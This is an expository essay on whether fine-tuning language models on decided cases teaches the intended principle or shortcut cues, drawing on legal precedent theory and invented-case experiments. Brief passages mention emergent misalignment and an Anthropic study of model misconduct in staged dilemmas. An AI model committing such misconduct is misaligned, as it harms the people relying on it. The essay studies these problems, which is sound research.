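# Whether fine-tuning on decided cases teaches a model the principle or only surface cues

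## What a decided case contains and what fine-tuning takes from it

Fine-tuning on decided cases means training an existing language model further on past cases and their verdicts, in the hope that it will judge new cases similarly. The verdicts may be court judgments, people's moral judgments of everyday conduct, or decisions about what an AI assistant should do. A model that reproduces them may have learned the reasons for them, or it may have learned some feature of the cases that merely happened to go with them. OpenAI acknowledges in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that its own models can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave in unintended ways in new situations.

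### The parts of a ruling

A ruling, or decided case, is a description of a situation together with the verdict on it, with or without stated reasons. The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, contains many short ones. In the version that OpenAI (2025) published in October 2025, a user in Toronto asks for the mayor's phone number and email address. The approved response gives the contact details of the mayor's office, and OpenAI marks a refusal as a violation. The user then asks for her personal cell phone number instead. This time the approved response declines, and offers to supply the office's details or to help the user get in touch through official channels. (OpenAI has since reorganised the Spec around five values, as CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reported in October 2026.)

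In the refusal, the facts are that a user wants an elected official's personal number, and the verdict is to decline. The rationale, which justifies the verdict and should govern later cases, is that people have a high expectation of privacy in a personal number, even when they hold public office. The apology and the offer of official channels are incidental because the verdict would stand without them.

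The response declines to provide personal phone numbers and other private contact information but doesn't explain why. OpenAI mentions the reason, the expectation of privacy, in its commentary above the example. A training file containing only the requests and responses would therefore omit it.

Court rulings are much longer, but lawyers break them down in a similar way. In common-law systems, such as those of England and the United States, past decisions help to make the law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* lists five parts of a judgment in these systems: the facts, the disputed question of law, the reasoning, the holding on that question, and the result (which party won). Lawyers call the part that binds later courts the *ratio decidendi* and any other views expressed in the judgment *obiter dicta*. Judges very rarely mark which is which,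 so readers have to work out the ratio for themselves.

Lawyers also disagree about where in a decided case to find the principle. *What About the Precedent* (Valvoda, Pimentel and colleagues, 2021) contrasts Lord Halsbury, who held in 1907 that the judge's arguments bind, with the legal scholar Arthur Goodhart, who argued in 1930 that the facts and outcome together do. Goodhart's point was partly practical, because many judgments contain little or no reasoning. Anyone who compiles training data from rulings faces much the same choice between including the arguments and listing only the facts and outcomes.

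### Applying and distinguishing

A court applies a past case when the new facts fall within that case's ratio and nothing about them calls for a different result. It distinguishes a past case by declining to follow it because a relevant fact differs. In the encyclopedia's example, a trustee, someone who holds property for another person's benefit, wrongfully gives the property away. The recipient paid nothing and knew nothing of the wrong, and a court orders her to return the property. In a later case, another recipient has also paid nothing, but she has used the property as security for a loan. Every fact in the earlier ratio is present, but the later court may still let her keep the property because she relied on the gift and would now be worse off if she had to return it.

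This freedom has limits. The new holding must retain the factors in the old one and be consistent with the old case's result. On one leading account, which treats a precedent as a decision on the balance of reasons, a court also cannot distinguish the old case by pointing to a fact that was already present in it. The later court could not excuse the second recipient simply for acting in good faith, because the first recipient also acted in good faith and lost.

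No two cases are identical, and a judge needs the rationale, or at least a view about it, to tell which differences matter. Suppose a city gives its mayor an official cell phone and prints the number on its website. A request for that number closely resembles the one the model refuses in OpenAI's example, and may even use the same words. But the mayor has no expectation of privacy for a published number, so the reason for refusing no longer applies.

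A matched pair is two cases that are alike except for one decisive fact, which changes the right verdict. The Toronto requests come close. A cleaner pair in the 2025 Spec consists of two requests for a classified ad seeking a roommate in Brooklyn, identical except that one user wants no white people and the other wants no parents. OpenAI approves an ad that leaves out the racial exclusion for the first user and an ad that excludes parents for the second, because race is on its list of protected characteristics and parenthood is not. Since the requests are otherwise identical, only the excluded group can explain the difference in verdict. But a model could get both right by responding only to the word "white", and further pairs, about religion or disability for instance, would be needed to check for that.

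OpenAI says it often places its examples near an important decision boundary, where a ruling is most informative. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objects that many examples in the 2026 revision have overdetermined answers and so teach little about difficult cases. The objection applies to any record of rulings, because when several considerations favour the same verdict, the case does not show which one decided it.

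### How a ruling changes a model

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares precedent in law with training data in AI, since judges and models both use patterns in past material to deal with new situations. The comparison is helpful, but it explains little of the mechanism, and nobody asks the model during training what a case stands for.

A language model contains a very large number of adjustable values, its weights. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Training compares this prediction with the token that actually follows in the recorded text, and measures the error as

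loss = −log *p*(recorded next token).

With natural logarithms, a model that gave the recorded token a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1, and one that gave it 0.1 has a loss of about 2.3. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the average loss. The model predicts each token from the recorded words before it rather than from its own earlier guesses. The textbook chapter *Large Language Models* describes pretraining, in which developers first do this on enormous quantities of text, mostly from the web. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of new data.

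For rulings, the new data are situations paired with the recorded response. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, explain that this kind of fine-tuning still trains the model to predict the next token, as in pretraining. It typically makes several passes over thousands of examples and uses a small fraction of the compute that pretraining required. Simple templates turn labelled records into text. For example, a film review and its label become the review, a question about whether the reviewer liked the film, and the answer. A court record can similarly become the facts of the case, a question about liability, and "yes" or "no". Some researchers instead attach a small classifier that outputs a label directly, but training still adjusts the weights according to how well the output matches the record.

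Label-only training is fine-tuning on situations and verdicts without any reasons. Write *x* for the situation and *y* for the verdict. If the loss counts only the response, it is

−log *p*(*y* | *x*),

where the bar means "given". Nothing in this expression depends on how the model arrived at *y*. Imagine one model whose refusals track the expectation of privacy and another whose refusals track the word "cell". If both give the recorded refusal a probability of 0.99, both have a loss of about 0.01, and training has no ground for preferring either.

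Reasoned training adds the reasons, *r*, to the recorded response. When they come before the verdict, the loss becomes

−log *p*(*r* | *x*) − log *p*(*y* | *x*, *r*).

When the training cases include reasons, the model has to predict the reasons from the situation, and then the verdict from both. A paragraph of reasons provides far more tokens to train on than a one-word verdict. The model is also penalised if it fails to match reasons to cases. But training rewards reproducing the reasons, and a model might learn to write about privacy whenever the word "cell" appears and then refuse as before. If the verdict comes before the reasons, the loss term for the verdict is the same as in label-only training.

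Including reasons in the training examples can make a large difference. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, reports that training a model on correct behaviour cut its rate of misconduct in staged dilemmas from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the responses also gave ethical reasons more often.

### Surface cues and shortcuts

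A surface cue is a feature, such as wording, topic, length or framing, that correlates with a verdict in the decided cases but does not justify it. A shortcut is a decision rule built on such cues. It scores well on familiar cases but fails when the cues and the rationale point to different verdicts. The term "shortcut" comes from research on neural networks, which include language models. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, brought together many failures that researchers had mostly treated as separate problems.

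Their simplest demonstration used a small network that sorted pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers moved the shapes to other positions, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned the locations and ignored the shapes. At least three rules fitted the training pictures: one based on shape, one on location, and one on the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. More pictures with the same arrangement, however many, could not have shown which rule the network was using. The researchers needed out-of-distribution cases, meaning test cases that differ in kind from the training cases, to find out.

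The systems in the review are now outdated, and their failures are not evidence that current language models make the same mistakes. The distinction between performance on a dataset and the ability the dataset was supposed to measure still applies. Geirhos and colleagues also point out that the intended rule depends on the observer. Nothing in the star and moon pictures made shape the correct rule rather than location. People who train a model on rulings similarly expect it to learn a particular rationale, and a cue is superficial only in relation to that rationale.

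One of the review's examples is a hiring tool that Amazon developed from real past human judgments about applicants. The tool favoured men. Removing the applicants' names would not have helped, because the model could infer gender from other details, such as the names of women's colleges. Here the cue, gender, may well have influenced the people who made the original decisions. A record of rulings reflects whatever influenced the people who made them, which can differ from any reason that would justify the rulings.

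### Three outcomes and a working test

A model fine-tuned on rulings may learn the rationale or a shortcut. It may also acquire a disposition much broader than the cases. This disposition can be mild. From the Toronto rulings, for instance, a model might pick up the incidental offer of help and become generally inclined to steer people towards official channels. An extreme form is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples produces broadly harmful behaviour. The table compares three imaginary models that all reproduce both Toronto verdicts.

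| New request | Learned the rationale | Refuses at the word "cell" | Steers people to official channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cell number that the city publishes for reaching the mayor | Gives it | Refuses | Gives it |
| The number that rings at the mayor's home | Refuses | Gives it | Refuses |
| Help with a letter to a newspaper criticising the mayor | Helps | Helps | Suggests the city's complaints office |

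The two requests for phone numbers expose the shortcut, because in each one the word and the reason for privacy lead to opposite answers. The broad disposition leads to the same answer as the reason for privacy on both, so it shows up only in the request about the newspaper. The privacy ruling doesn't apply to that request, so training should not have changed the model's answer.

This suggests measuring how well a model has learned the principle by how often it decides correctly when the principle and the cue favor different verdicts. Suppose a tester writes 100 yes-or-no cases of this kind. A model that relies wholly on the cue gets none right, one that guesses gets about 50, and one that follows the principle gets all of them. Testers can also edit the decisive fact in a case and check whether the verdict changes as it should. The share of cases in which it does is the model's counterfactual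 consistency. Changing only the cue is just as useful, since the verdict should then stay the same.

A good score rules out only the cues that the tester thought to vary. Geirhos and colleagues recount an experiment in which rats seemed to navigate a maze by small differences in colour, until the researchers discovered that the rats were smelling the paint. The test also measures only which verdicts a model reaches on cases chosen to separate one rule from another, so it leaves open whether the model "understands" the principle in any further sense.

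## Why a record of rulings does not settle which principle is learned

Even a large, accurate and consistent record of rulings may not determine how a model trained on it will decide the next case. Many rules fit the same record, training penalises a model very little for relying on a cue that reliably predicts the rulings, and networks tend to learn easy features first.

### Eight rulings and four rules

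A developer might have eight rulings from which to teach an assistant how to handle requests for people's addresses. In all eight, the person whose address is requested either works from home or has no business, so every address is a home address.

| Request | Ruling |
|---|---|
| A customer returning a cracked bowl asks for the mailing address of a potter, who prints it on her invoices | Give |
| A client returning a contract asks for the mailing address of an architect, who lists it on his website | Give |
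| A timber merchant with an order to deliver asks for the mailing address of a carpenter, who supplied it for deliveries | Give |
| A bookseller with copies to be signed asks for the mailing address of a novelist, who offers it to bookshops | Give |
| A man asks where his former girlfriend lives | Refuse |
| A woman asks where her sister's new boyfriend lives | Refuse |
| A man asks where a former neighbour lives | Refuse |
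| A woman asks where an old classmate lives | Refuse |

In the four refusals, nobody has agreed to share the address and the user gives no reason for wanting it.

Under the consent principle the developer has in mind, the model should refuse unless the person has agreed that people in the user's position may have the address. The model would give the same eight answers if it followed a wording rule and refused whenever the request contained "lives", or a topic rule and refused requests about private life but granted requests about business. The answers also fit a general suspicion of users, which would lead the model to refuse any request, about addresses or anything else, unless the user offered an innocent reason for it.

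New cases can separate the four.

| New request | Wording | Topic | Consent | Suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A customer collecting a cake asks where the baker lives; she invites customers to her door | Refuse | Give | Give | Give |
| A man with a birthday card to post asks for the mailing address of a cousin, who wants relatives to have it | Give | Refuse | Give | Give |
| A user gives no reason for wanting the mailing address of a plumber, who advertises it to everyone | Give | Give | Give | Refuse |
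| A client returning a contract asks for the mailing address of an architect who has told people not to pass it on | Give | Give | Refuse | Give |
| A user gives no reason for asking how to remove a door lock | Help | Help | Help | Refuse |

These four rules are only some of those that fit the record. Each address request can be described by four yes-or-no features: whether it contains "lives", whether it concerns private life, whether consent is missing and whether a reason is missing. These features have 16 possible combinations, and the eight rulings cover only two of them, because in each ruling the features are either all present or all absent. A rule can give either outcome for each of the other 14 combinations, so 2¹⁴, or 16,384, rules agree with the record. Eight thousand more rulings of the same two kinds would not eliminate any of them.

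A single well-chosen ruling helps much more. If the developer adds the case of the architect who wants his address kept private, with the verdict "refuse", that rules out the wording rule, the topic rule and the rule of general suspicion. Hybrid rules still fit, however. One refuses if consent is missing or if the word "lives" appears, and ruling it out takes the baker's case. Adding the first four new cases, each decided by consent, still leaves 1,024 (2¹⁰) rules that fit the record.

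Most of these rules are absurd, such as one that follows consent unless exactly two of the four features are present, and then does the opposite. Nobody expects a network to learn one at random, so the result depends on which rules training favours, and this can differ between training runs. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) summarises work by D'Amour and colleagues, who found that in many areas of machine learning, models that performed equally well in training behaved differently on the data they were later used on.

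### What a reliable cue costs in training

Real records are rarely as tidy as the eight rulings. Suppose the developer has 1,000 rulings, and the word "lives" points to the right verdict in 950 of them. A model that relies on the word gets those 950 right and the other 50, where the word and the principle conflict, wrong. If the developer sets aside some of the same rulings as a test, the model will score about 95%, which will look like success.

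The loss function from the previous section shows how much pressure remains. A model that knows only the cue does best by giving the cue's verdict a probability of 0.95. Its average loss is then

−0.95 log 0.95 − 0.05 log 0.05 ≈ 0.20,

compared with 0.69 for a model that guesses and nearly zero for one that applies the principle with confidence. The cue alone therefore achieves about 70% of the possible improvement. If it agreed with the verdict in 99% of cases, the remaining loss would be only 0.06, and if it always agreed, there would be none.

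The penalty is small on average but very uneven. Each of the 50 conflicting cases has a loss of about 3.0 and each of the others about 0.05, so the conflicting cases account for three-quarters of the total. Training can therefore reduce the loss substantially by moving the model beyond the cue. But a large model that sees the same file several times can also reduce that loss by memorising the 50 conflicting cases, and it would then still decide every new case by the cue.

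Mistakes in the record can make the cue a better predictor of the verdicts than the principle. If the people who made the rulings misapplied their own principle in 6% of cases, the principle would predict 94% of the verdicts and the cue 95%. There may be no rule that fits a legal record perfectly. Horty and Bench-Capon (2012), in *A factor-based definition of precedential constraint*, cite earlier work showing that people rarely find a theory that explains every case in a substantial collection. Even when the rule is known, high accuracy is little evidence that a model has learned it, as Bench-Capon had found with networks trained on an invented welfare benefit, which the next section describes.

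### What networks learn first

Researchers call the tendency of neural networks to favour simple patterns over complex ones simplicity bias. The simplest case is a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a condition for when a cue dominates the feature that really determines the label:

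*s*(2*a* − 1) > *c*.

Here *c* is the strength of the true feature, meaning the size of its signal in the input, *s* is the strength of the cue, and *a* is the share of cases in which the cue agrees with the label. The factor 2*a* − 1 is the rate of agreement minus the rate of disagreement. If all the weights start at zero, the first step of gradient descent moves each one in proportion to its side of this inequality. With 95% agreement, 2*a* − 1 is 0.9, so the cue dominates if it is just over 11% stronger than the true feature. With 75% agreement, it must be more than twice as strong. In simulations with artificial data, the model's behaviour changed at the predicted boundary.

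Language models also learn simple statistics early. *Position* (2026), a review that urges researchers to study how models change during training, cites Chang and Bergen's (2025) finding that early in training, language models form a small subnetwork that predicts a word from the one before it. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) points out that a model can often predict the same text from particular phrases, sentence templates, style, topic or shallow associations of meaning, and argues that a model with low loss tends to have found the easiest of these. It proposes repeating or rephrasing the difficult examples so that the model learns easy and difficult features at a more even pace.

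It does not follow that a model stays with the easy feature. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the data. The total length for a rule is

bits to describe the rule + *N* × (bits per case to correct its errors),

where *N* is the number of cases. A crude rule is cheap to describe, but its errors add up as the record grows. Suppose, for illustration, that the consent principle takes 1,000 more bits to describe than the wording rule and then predicts every verdict. A cue that is right 95% of the time costs about 0.29 bits per case, so the principle becomes the shorter description after about 3,500 cases. For a cue that is right 99% of the time, it takes about 12,400.

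Marty and colleagues tested the theory on small image networks that judged whether a handwritten digit was above or below five. The digit's colour was an easy but unreliable cue. With little data the networks relied on colour, and with more they switched to shape. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 across the variations the researchers tried.

More data did not always help. In another version, the images also carried small watermarks drawn from many patterns, which were hard to learn but predicted the label better than the shape did. The networks relied on shape most at intermediate amounts of data, then shifted to the watermarks as the data increased. A very large set of rulings might have a similar effect if it let a model recognise individual judges by their prose and predict their habits.

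Simplicity bias can also favour the intended rule. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compared optimizers, the procedures that adjust a network's weights to reduce its errors. The researchers trained networks on images of handwritten digits, adding to each a bright pixel whose position also identified the digit, so either feature alone predicted every training label. When they then paired digits with the wrong pixels, the network trained with ordinary stochastic gradient descent mostly followed the digit's shape, while the one trained with Muon, a newer and faster optimizer, mostly followed the pixel. Stochastic gradient descent learns features one at a time, strongest first, and here the shape was the stronger feature. Muon learns features together, so it gave better results once the researchers made the pixel bright enough.

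Identical training data led to different rules under different optimizers, which is direct evidence that the record does not settle the rule. The result also shows that a feature's strength is separate from its superficiality. *Position* raises a further doubt about the bias towards simplicity. Networks may favour patterns that occur very often in their data, and those patterns may happen to be simple. If so, the remedy would change for someone training on rulings, because a common cue would be dangerous even if it were complicated. All these experiments used linear models, small networks or models in pretraining, so they give a reason to expect shortcuts in a fine-tuned language model but do not show how often shortcuts occur.

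### What a stated reason adds to a verdict

Legal theorists have asked a similar question about how much a court's past decision settles. The philosopher Horty (2025) examines it in his book *The Logic of Precedent*. He developed two well-known formal models of precedent, both of which describe a case as a set of factors, which are legally relevant facts that each favour one side.

Under the result model, a verdict binds a later court only if the new case is at least as strong for the winning side. The new case must contain every factor that favoured the winner in the old one, and nothing in the loser's favour that the old case lacked. Write *W* and *L* for the winner's and loser's factors in the old case, and *W*′ and *L*′ for the factors on the same sides in the new one. The verdict binds if

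*W* ⊆ *W*′ and *L*′ ⊆ *L*,

where ⊆ means "is contained in".

The reason model, which Horty and Bench-Capon set out in detail, also uses the court's stated reason, *R*. This consists of some or all of the factors in *W*. By deciding as it did, the court ranked *R* above everything on the losing side, and later courts may not reverse that ranking. A single precedent therefore binds if

*R* ⊆ *W*′ and *L*′ ⊆ *L*.

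The only change is that *R* replaces *W*. Since *R* is usually smaller, more new cases contain it.

*Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent* (Mullins, 2026) gives the example of an airline that would not let a passenger bring a dog on board. The dog was an assistance animal and was on a leash, and both factors favoured the passenger. The dog also posed a safety or hygiene risk, which favoured the airline. The court found that the airline had discriminated, giving as its reason that the dog was an assistance animal. The two tests give these results for new passengers.

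| New case | Verdict alone (result model) | Verdict with reason (reason model) |
|---|---|---|
| Assistance dog, on a leash, no risk | Passenger must win | Passenger must win |
| Assistance dog, off the leash, some risk | Open | Passenger must win |
| Pet dog, on a leash, some risk | Open | Open |
| Assistance dog, on a leash, some risk, no advance notice to the airline | Open | Open |

In the case of the dog off its leash, a later court cannot tell from the verdict alone whether the leash was necessary for the passenger to win the earlier case, but the stated reason shows that it was not. In the last case, the lack of notice is a new factor in the airline's favor, so the court may distinguish the precedent even under the reason model.

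How much a reason adds depends on how the court frames it. If the court had cited both the leash and the dog's status, *R* would equal *W* and the two models would agree. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) treats the result model as a special case of the reason model, in which courts always cite everything in the winner's favour. Similarly, an explanation in training data that lists every sympathetic fact in a case gives little more guidance than the verdict.

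Mullins also describes how a later court that dislikes a precedent can weaken its reason by reading further facts into it, for instance by holding that the airline case was always about leashed assistance dogs. He proves that if courts may do this without limit, the reason model collapses into the result model. He resists the collapse by treating such rereadings as a restricted form of overruling, which needs its own justification. Fine-tuning has no such restriction, so a network trained on the stated reason may still base its verdicts on whether the dog was leashed.

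The formal models also start with a list of factors, each already assigned to the side it favours, so a word like "lives" never enters the comparison. Compiling that list takes considerable work. Horty and Bench-Capon note that judges rarely if ever refer to factors explicitly, and that the researchers who compiled factors for trade-secret law relied on legal treatises as well as decisions. Label-only training supplies the facts and outcomes that the result model uses, but not the list. It also gives no warning when rulings contradict each other. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) works through a set of trade-secret cases in which one precedent requires a verdict for the plaintiff and another requires a verdict for the defendant on the same facts. A lawyer would notice the conflict, but gradient descent would fit whatever compromise lowered the average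 loss.

### How far models resemble judges

Caputo argues that law and AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human values, both rely on past patterns and share the problem of guiding decisions in situations nobody foresaw. Caputo even says that models that interpret language and choose among courses of action are in effect acting as judges.

Precedents, like fine-tuning examples, can support several rules equally well. In Caputo's account, a judge then chooses among the rules by appealing to justice, equity, policy or principle. Legal theorists disagree about how much to rely on such principles. Ronald Dworkin made them central to legal interpretation. Cass Sunstein hoped judges could mostly manage with analogies between particular cases, but he later accepted that only general principles can show which similarities matter. Caputo concludes that reasoning by analogy is incomplete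 on its own. The address rulings illustrate this, since each new request resembles some of the old ones in some respect.

Caputo connects Dworkin's approach with Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model on feedback from another AI that follows written principles. Caputo connects Sunstein's approach with a University of Washington project that collects cases to guide AI systems. The project's researchers asked legal experts which facts, such as a person's age, would change their view of a case, then used a language model to write variants with those facts changed. When Caputo described the project, nobody had yet trained a model on the collection. Caputo expects cases to make a model's behaviour more predictable than abstract principles do, because the examples give words like "fairness" specific content.

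That expectation is plausible for the Washington collection, whose variants are designed to bring out the facts that matter, but much less plausible for a record like the eight address rulings. Caputo's essay is legal theory and contains no experiment on either. The comparison between judges and networks is also incomplete. A judge who picks one of several possible rules has to defend the choice in public, and an appeal court may reject it, whereas the rule a network learns is a by-product of its loss, its optimizer and its starting weights.

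### Concepts from pretraining

The main reply to the argument is that a language model has already been pretrained when it sees the eight rulings. Its pretraining text included many discussions of privacy and permission. If it already has a concept of consent, fine-tuning may only need to connect that concept to the verdict. The 16,384 rules would then be far from equally likely, and the weights would already contain the outside principles that Caputo's judge needs.

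Pretraining would shorten the description of the intended principle. If it cut the extra description length of the consent principle from 1,000 bits to 100, the model would switch away from a cue with 95% agreement after about 350 cases instead of 3,500. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining has this kind of effect, but they did not test it, since they trained all their networks from random weights.

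Some evidence suggests that models represent the legal concepts. Zhang and Ashley (2026), in *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, studied 26 factors from trade-secret law, such as whether a company took security measures or a competitor bribed its employee. They gave short invented passages to three small pretrained models and trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity. The classifiers detected every factor almost perfectly, but so did a classifier that used only the words and word pairs in the passages. The experiment therefore could not show whether the models represented the concepts or only their usual wording. A harder test would keep the vocabulary the same and vary the legal point, such as whether a rival actually worked out the secret by taking the product apart or merely could have. Even if a classifier could detect a concept in that test, the model might not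 use the concept to reach its verdicts.

For the reply to succeed, pretraining must also favour the intended principle over its rivals. A model that has read about consent has also read about suspicious officials, stalkers and the difference between private and business matters. Pretraining makes rules based on any of these easier to learn, and a rule based on the word "lives" was already easy. The rulings in the record fit all of these rules, so which one the model learns depends on which is easiest to connect to the verdict.

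The developer's principle may also differ from the ordinary concept. Suppose the company's policy counts consent only if the person gave it in writing within the past year. Pretraining would draw the model towards the everyday notion, which fits the eight rulings just as well. Caputo reports that Kundu and colleagues raised a similar worry about very general instructions. They pointed out that a model told to do what is "good for humanity" will fill in the meaning from its training data, perhaps favouring the perspectives most common there.

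The reply is strongest, then, when the intended principle is familiar and the record includes some cases in which the principle conflicts with the obvious cues. Variety in the data matters even for networks with no human concepts to draw on. According to *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026), Kawata and colleagues showed that a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, learned a shortcut based on position from data with little diversity and a general method of looking up content from more diverse data. Their theory predicts a sharp transition between the two.

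A developer can test the reply directly. If it is right, a pretrained model fine-tuned on the eight ambiguous rulings should give the baker's address and withhold the second architect's, and adding a handful of such cases to the training file should correct most of its remaining errors. The developer should also test the model on the new requests before fine-tuning. If the model already decides them by consent and still does so afterwards, it has kept a principle from pretraining, and its correct answers are not evidence that the rulings taught it one.

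## Experiments with invented cases whose governing rule is known

An experimenter can write a rule first and have a program generate cases from it. The experimenter then knows the right verdict in every possible case, including cases designed to separate the rule from a particular shortcut. Real rulings rarely allow this. Besides the disputes and mistakes already described, court texts contain language that gives away the verdict because it was written after the decision, a problem called leakage. Invented cases avoid these problems but are much simpler than real ones.

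### A fictional welfare benefit

The classic experiment of this kind is more than thirty years old. Bench-Capon (1993), in *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, invented a benefit for pensioners who visit a spouse in hospital. He chose an artificial problem because nobody can judge a network's rationale in a field that nobody understands. A claimant had to meet all six of these conditions:

1. The claimant is of pensionable age (60 for a woman, 65 for a man).
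2. The claimant has paid contributions in four of the last five relevant years.
3. The claimant is the patient's spouse.
4. The claimant is not absent from the UK.
5. The claimant has no more than £3,000 in capital.
6. The hospital is less than 50 miles away if the patient is an in-patient, and further away than that if the patient is an out-patient.

The third and fourth conditions each depend on a single yes-or-no fact. Age and distance are harder because they interact with other facts. Sex matters only for claimants between 60 and 65, and living close to the hospital helps the spouse of an in-patient but disqualifies the spouse of an out-patient.

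A program generated 2,400 training cases, each with 12 relevant inputs and 52 noise inputs. Half the cases met all six conditions. In the other half, the program made 200 cases fail each condition and filled in their remaining facts at random. Bench-Capon trained three small networks on these cases, with one, two and three hidden layers (layers of units between the inputs and the output). They decided 99.25%, 98.90% and 98.75% of 2,000 new cases correctly, respectively.

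He then tested what the networks had learned about age by constructing cases that met the other five conditions and varying the claimant's age from 0 to 100 for both sexes. A network that had learned the rule would switch from refusing to granting the benefit at 60 for women and 65 for men. The networks with one and two hidden layers granted it at almost any age. Only the network with three layers, the least accurate of the three, took some account of age, but it granted the benefit far too early and treated the difference between the sexes as 15 years instead of five. All three networks ignored the distance condition.

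### How four conditions can give 99% accuracy

Bench-Capon's explanation was that a case which fails one condition usually fails others too. Suppose a network applies only the spouse condition and treats the other five as met. It correctly rejects the 200 cases that target the spouse condition and about half of the other 1,000 failing cases, which fail that condition by chance, for a total of about 700. The table shows the rest of the calculation.

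| Conditions known | Failing cases that target one of them | Others caught by chance | Total caught, of 1,200 | Accuracy on all 2,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 500 | 700 | 79.2% |
| 2 | 400 | 600 | 1,000 | 91.7% |
| 3 | 600 | 525 | 1,125 | 96.9% |
| 4 | 800 | 375 | 1,175 | 99.0% |

In general, a network that knows *k* of the six conditions misses

200 × (6 − *k*) / 2^*k*

failing cases, because there are 200 × (6 − *k*) cases that target an unknown condition and each known condition catches half of those that remain. With four conditions known, it misses only 25 cases. The last two conditions together are worth about one percentage point of accuracy, so training puts very little pressure on a network to learn them.

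If this explanation is right, the networks should do much worse on cases that fail only one condition, because they can't get the right answer by detecting another failed condition. Their accuracy on these cases dropped to 72.25%, 76.67% and 74.33%.

Bench-Capon next retrained the networks on a new set of 2,400 cases in which every failing case failed exactly one condition. The networks with one and two hidden layers now scored 97.91% and 98.08% on single-failure cases. The one with three hidden layers did not converge and never got much above 80%. The two successful networks also came closer to the rule. In one graph, women qualify at about 45 and men at about 50. Both ages are 15 years too low, but the five-year gap is correct. The distance condition took effect at about 40 miles instead of 50.

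Their accuracy on the original test hardly changed, at 99.25% and 99.00%. That test alone would have given no sign that the networks had needed to improve or that they had improved.

Records of real cases might resemble either training set. Bench-Capon suggested that people tend to claim a benefit only when they have some chance of getting it, so most real refusals might result from failing only one or two conditions. That would make real records more instructive than randomly generated cases. But the argument assumes that claimants roughly understand the rules, and he did not regard it as conclusive.

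He also tried to recover the rule by training a network in reverse, to predict the facts from the verdict. The results picked out most of the relevant inputs, but two noise inputs ranked above sex, and distance and patient status did not stand out. Newer tools, such as those Steging, Renooij and Verheij tried in *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI*, show which features affect a network's output, but not the rule that connects them.

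### More data or better cases

The 1993 training set was small by current standards, so the networks might have needed more cases. Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, repeated the experiment with modern software, using training sets of 2,400 and 50,000 cases and averaging the results over 50 runs. They also built test sets that each varied the facts relevant to one condition while keeping the other conditions satisfied. These are their results for networks with one hidden layer.

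| Training cases | Ordinary test | Single-failure test | Age and sex test | Distance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 ordinary | 99.0% | 72.4% | 52.1% | 50.1% |
| 50,000 ordinary | 99.8% | 81.0% | 60.2% | 64.4% |
| 2,400 single-failure | 96.1% | 90.5% | 86.4% | 85.8% |
| 50,000 single-failure | 99.6% | 98.5% | 98.5% | 97.2% |

Twenty times as much ordinary data helped the networks only modestly with age and distance. They learned far more about both conditions from the 2,400 single-failure cases than from the 50,000 ordinary ones. Yet the networks trained on single-failure cases scored lower on the ordinary test, so anyone choosing by accuracy on that test would have picked the networks with the worse rationale.

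The way the researchers generated the cases explains why the networks learned so little from ordinary data. A randomly generated claimant has only about a 1.4% chance of meeting the conditions on contributions, marriage, absence and capital. A network that applied those four conditions perfectly but ignored age and distance would therefore be right on about 99.8% of ordinary cases, and the networks trained on 50,000 ordinary cases scored the same. Such a network would be right on 83% of single-failure cases, since a third of the refusals are due to age or distance. The trained networks scored between 81% and 83% on those cases.

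The networks could learn the conditions they had missed. When Steging and colleagues removed the noise and the other four conditions, so that eligibility depended only on age and distance, networks of the same kinds scored about 98% or more on both dedicated tests.

Other kinds of learner have missed other parts of the rule. *Arguments, rules and cases in law* mentions a later project on the same invented benefit, in which a rule-learning algorithm achieved high accuracy with a theory that left out the contributions condition. In another project, an expert explained to a rule-learning program why particular claims it had misclassified should fail. After six explanations, the program had a very accurate set of rules whose only flaw was a slightly wrong distance threshold.

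### Dutch tort law

Steging and colleagues generated invented cases from a real legal rule, the part of Dutch tort law that covers when a person must repair damage caused by a wrongful act. The act must be unlawful, it must be imputable to the person, it must have caused damage, and the rule the person broke must exist to prevent that kind of damage. An act is imputable if it results from the person's fault or from a cause for which the person is answerable by law or common opinion.

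Ten yes-or-no features describe each case, so there are 1,024 (2¹⁰) possible cases. The person has a duty to repair the damage in 112 of them. The researchers trained networks on 500 cases, half with a duty and half without. The networks were right in 98% to 99% of new cases with the same balance, and in 97% to 98% of all 1,024 possible cases.

The dedicated test for imputability consisted of the 128 cases that met every other condition. The act was imputable in 112 of these. The networks scored between 91% and 94%, only slightly above the 87.5% that a network would score if it ignored imputability altogether.

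Steging and colleagues report that the network with three hidden layers was wrong about 87.5% of the non-imputable acts. That would be 14 of the 16 such acts among the 128 cases, so its accuracy could be at most 89.1%. But their accuracy table gives 91.45%, or about 11 errors. If all 11 were on non-imputable acts, the error rate on those acts was about 68%. The same calculation gives about 70% for the network with one hidden layer and 45% for the network with two.

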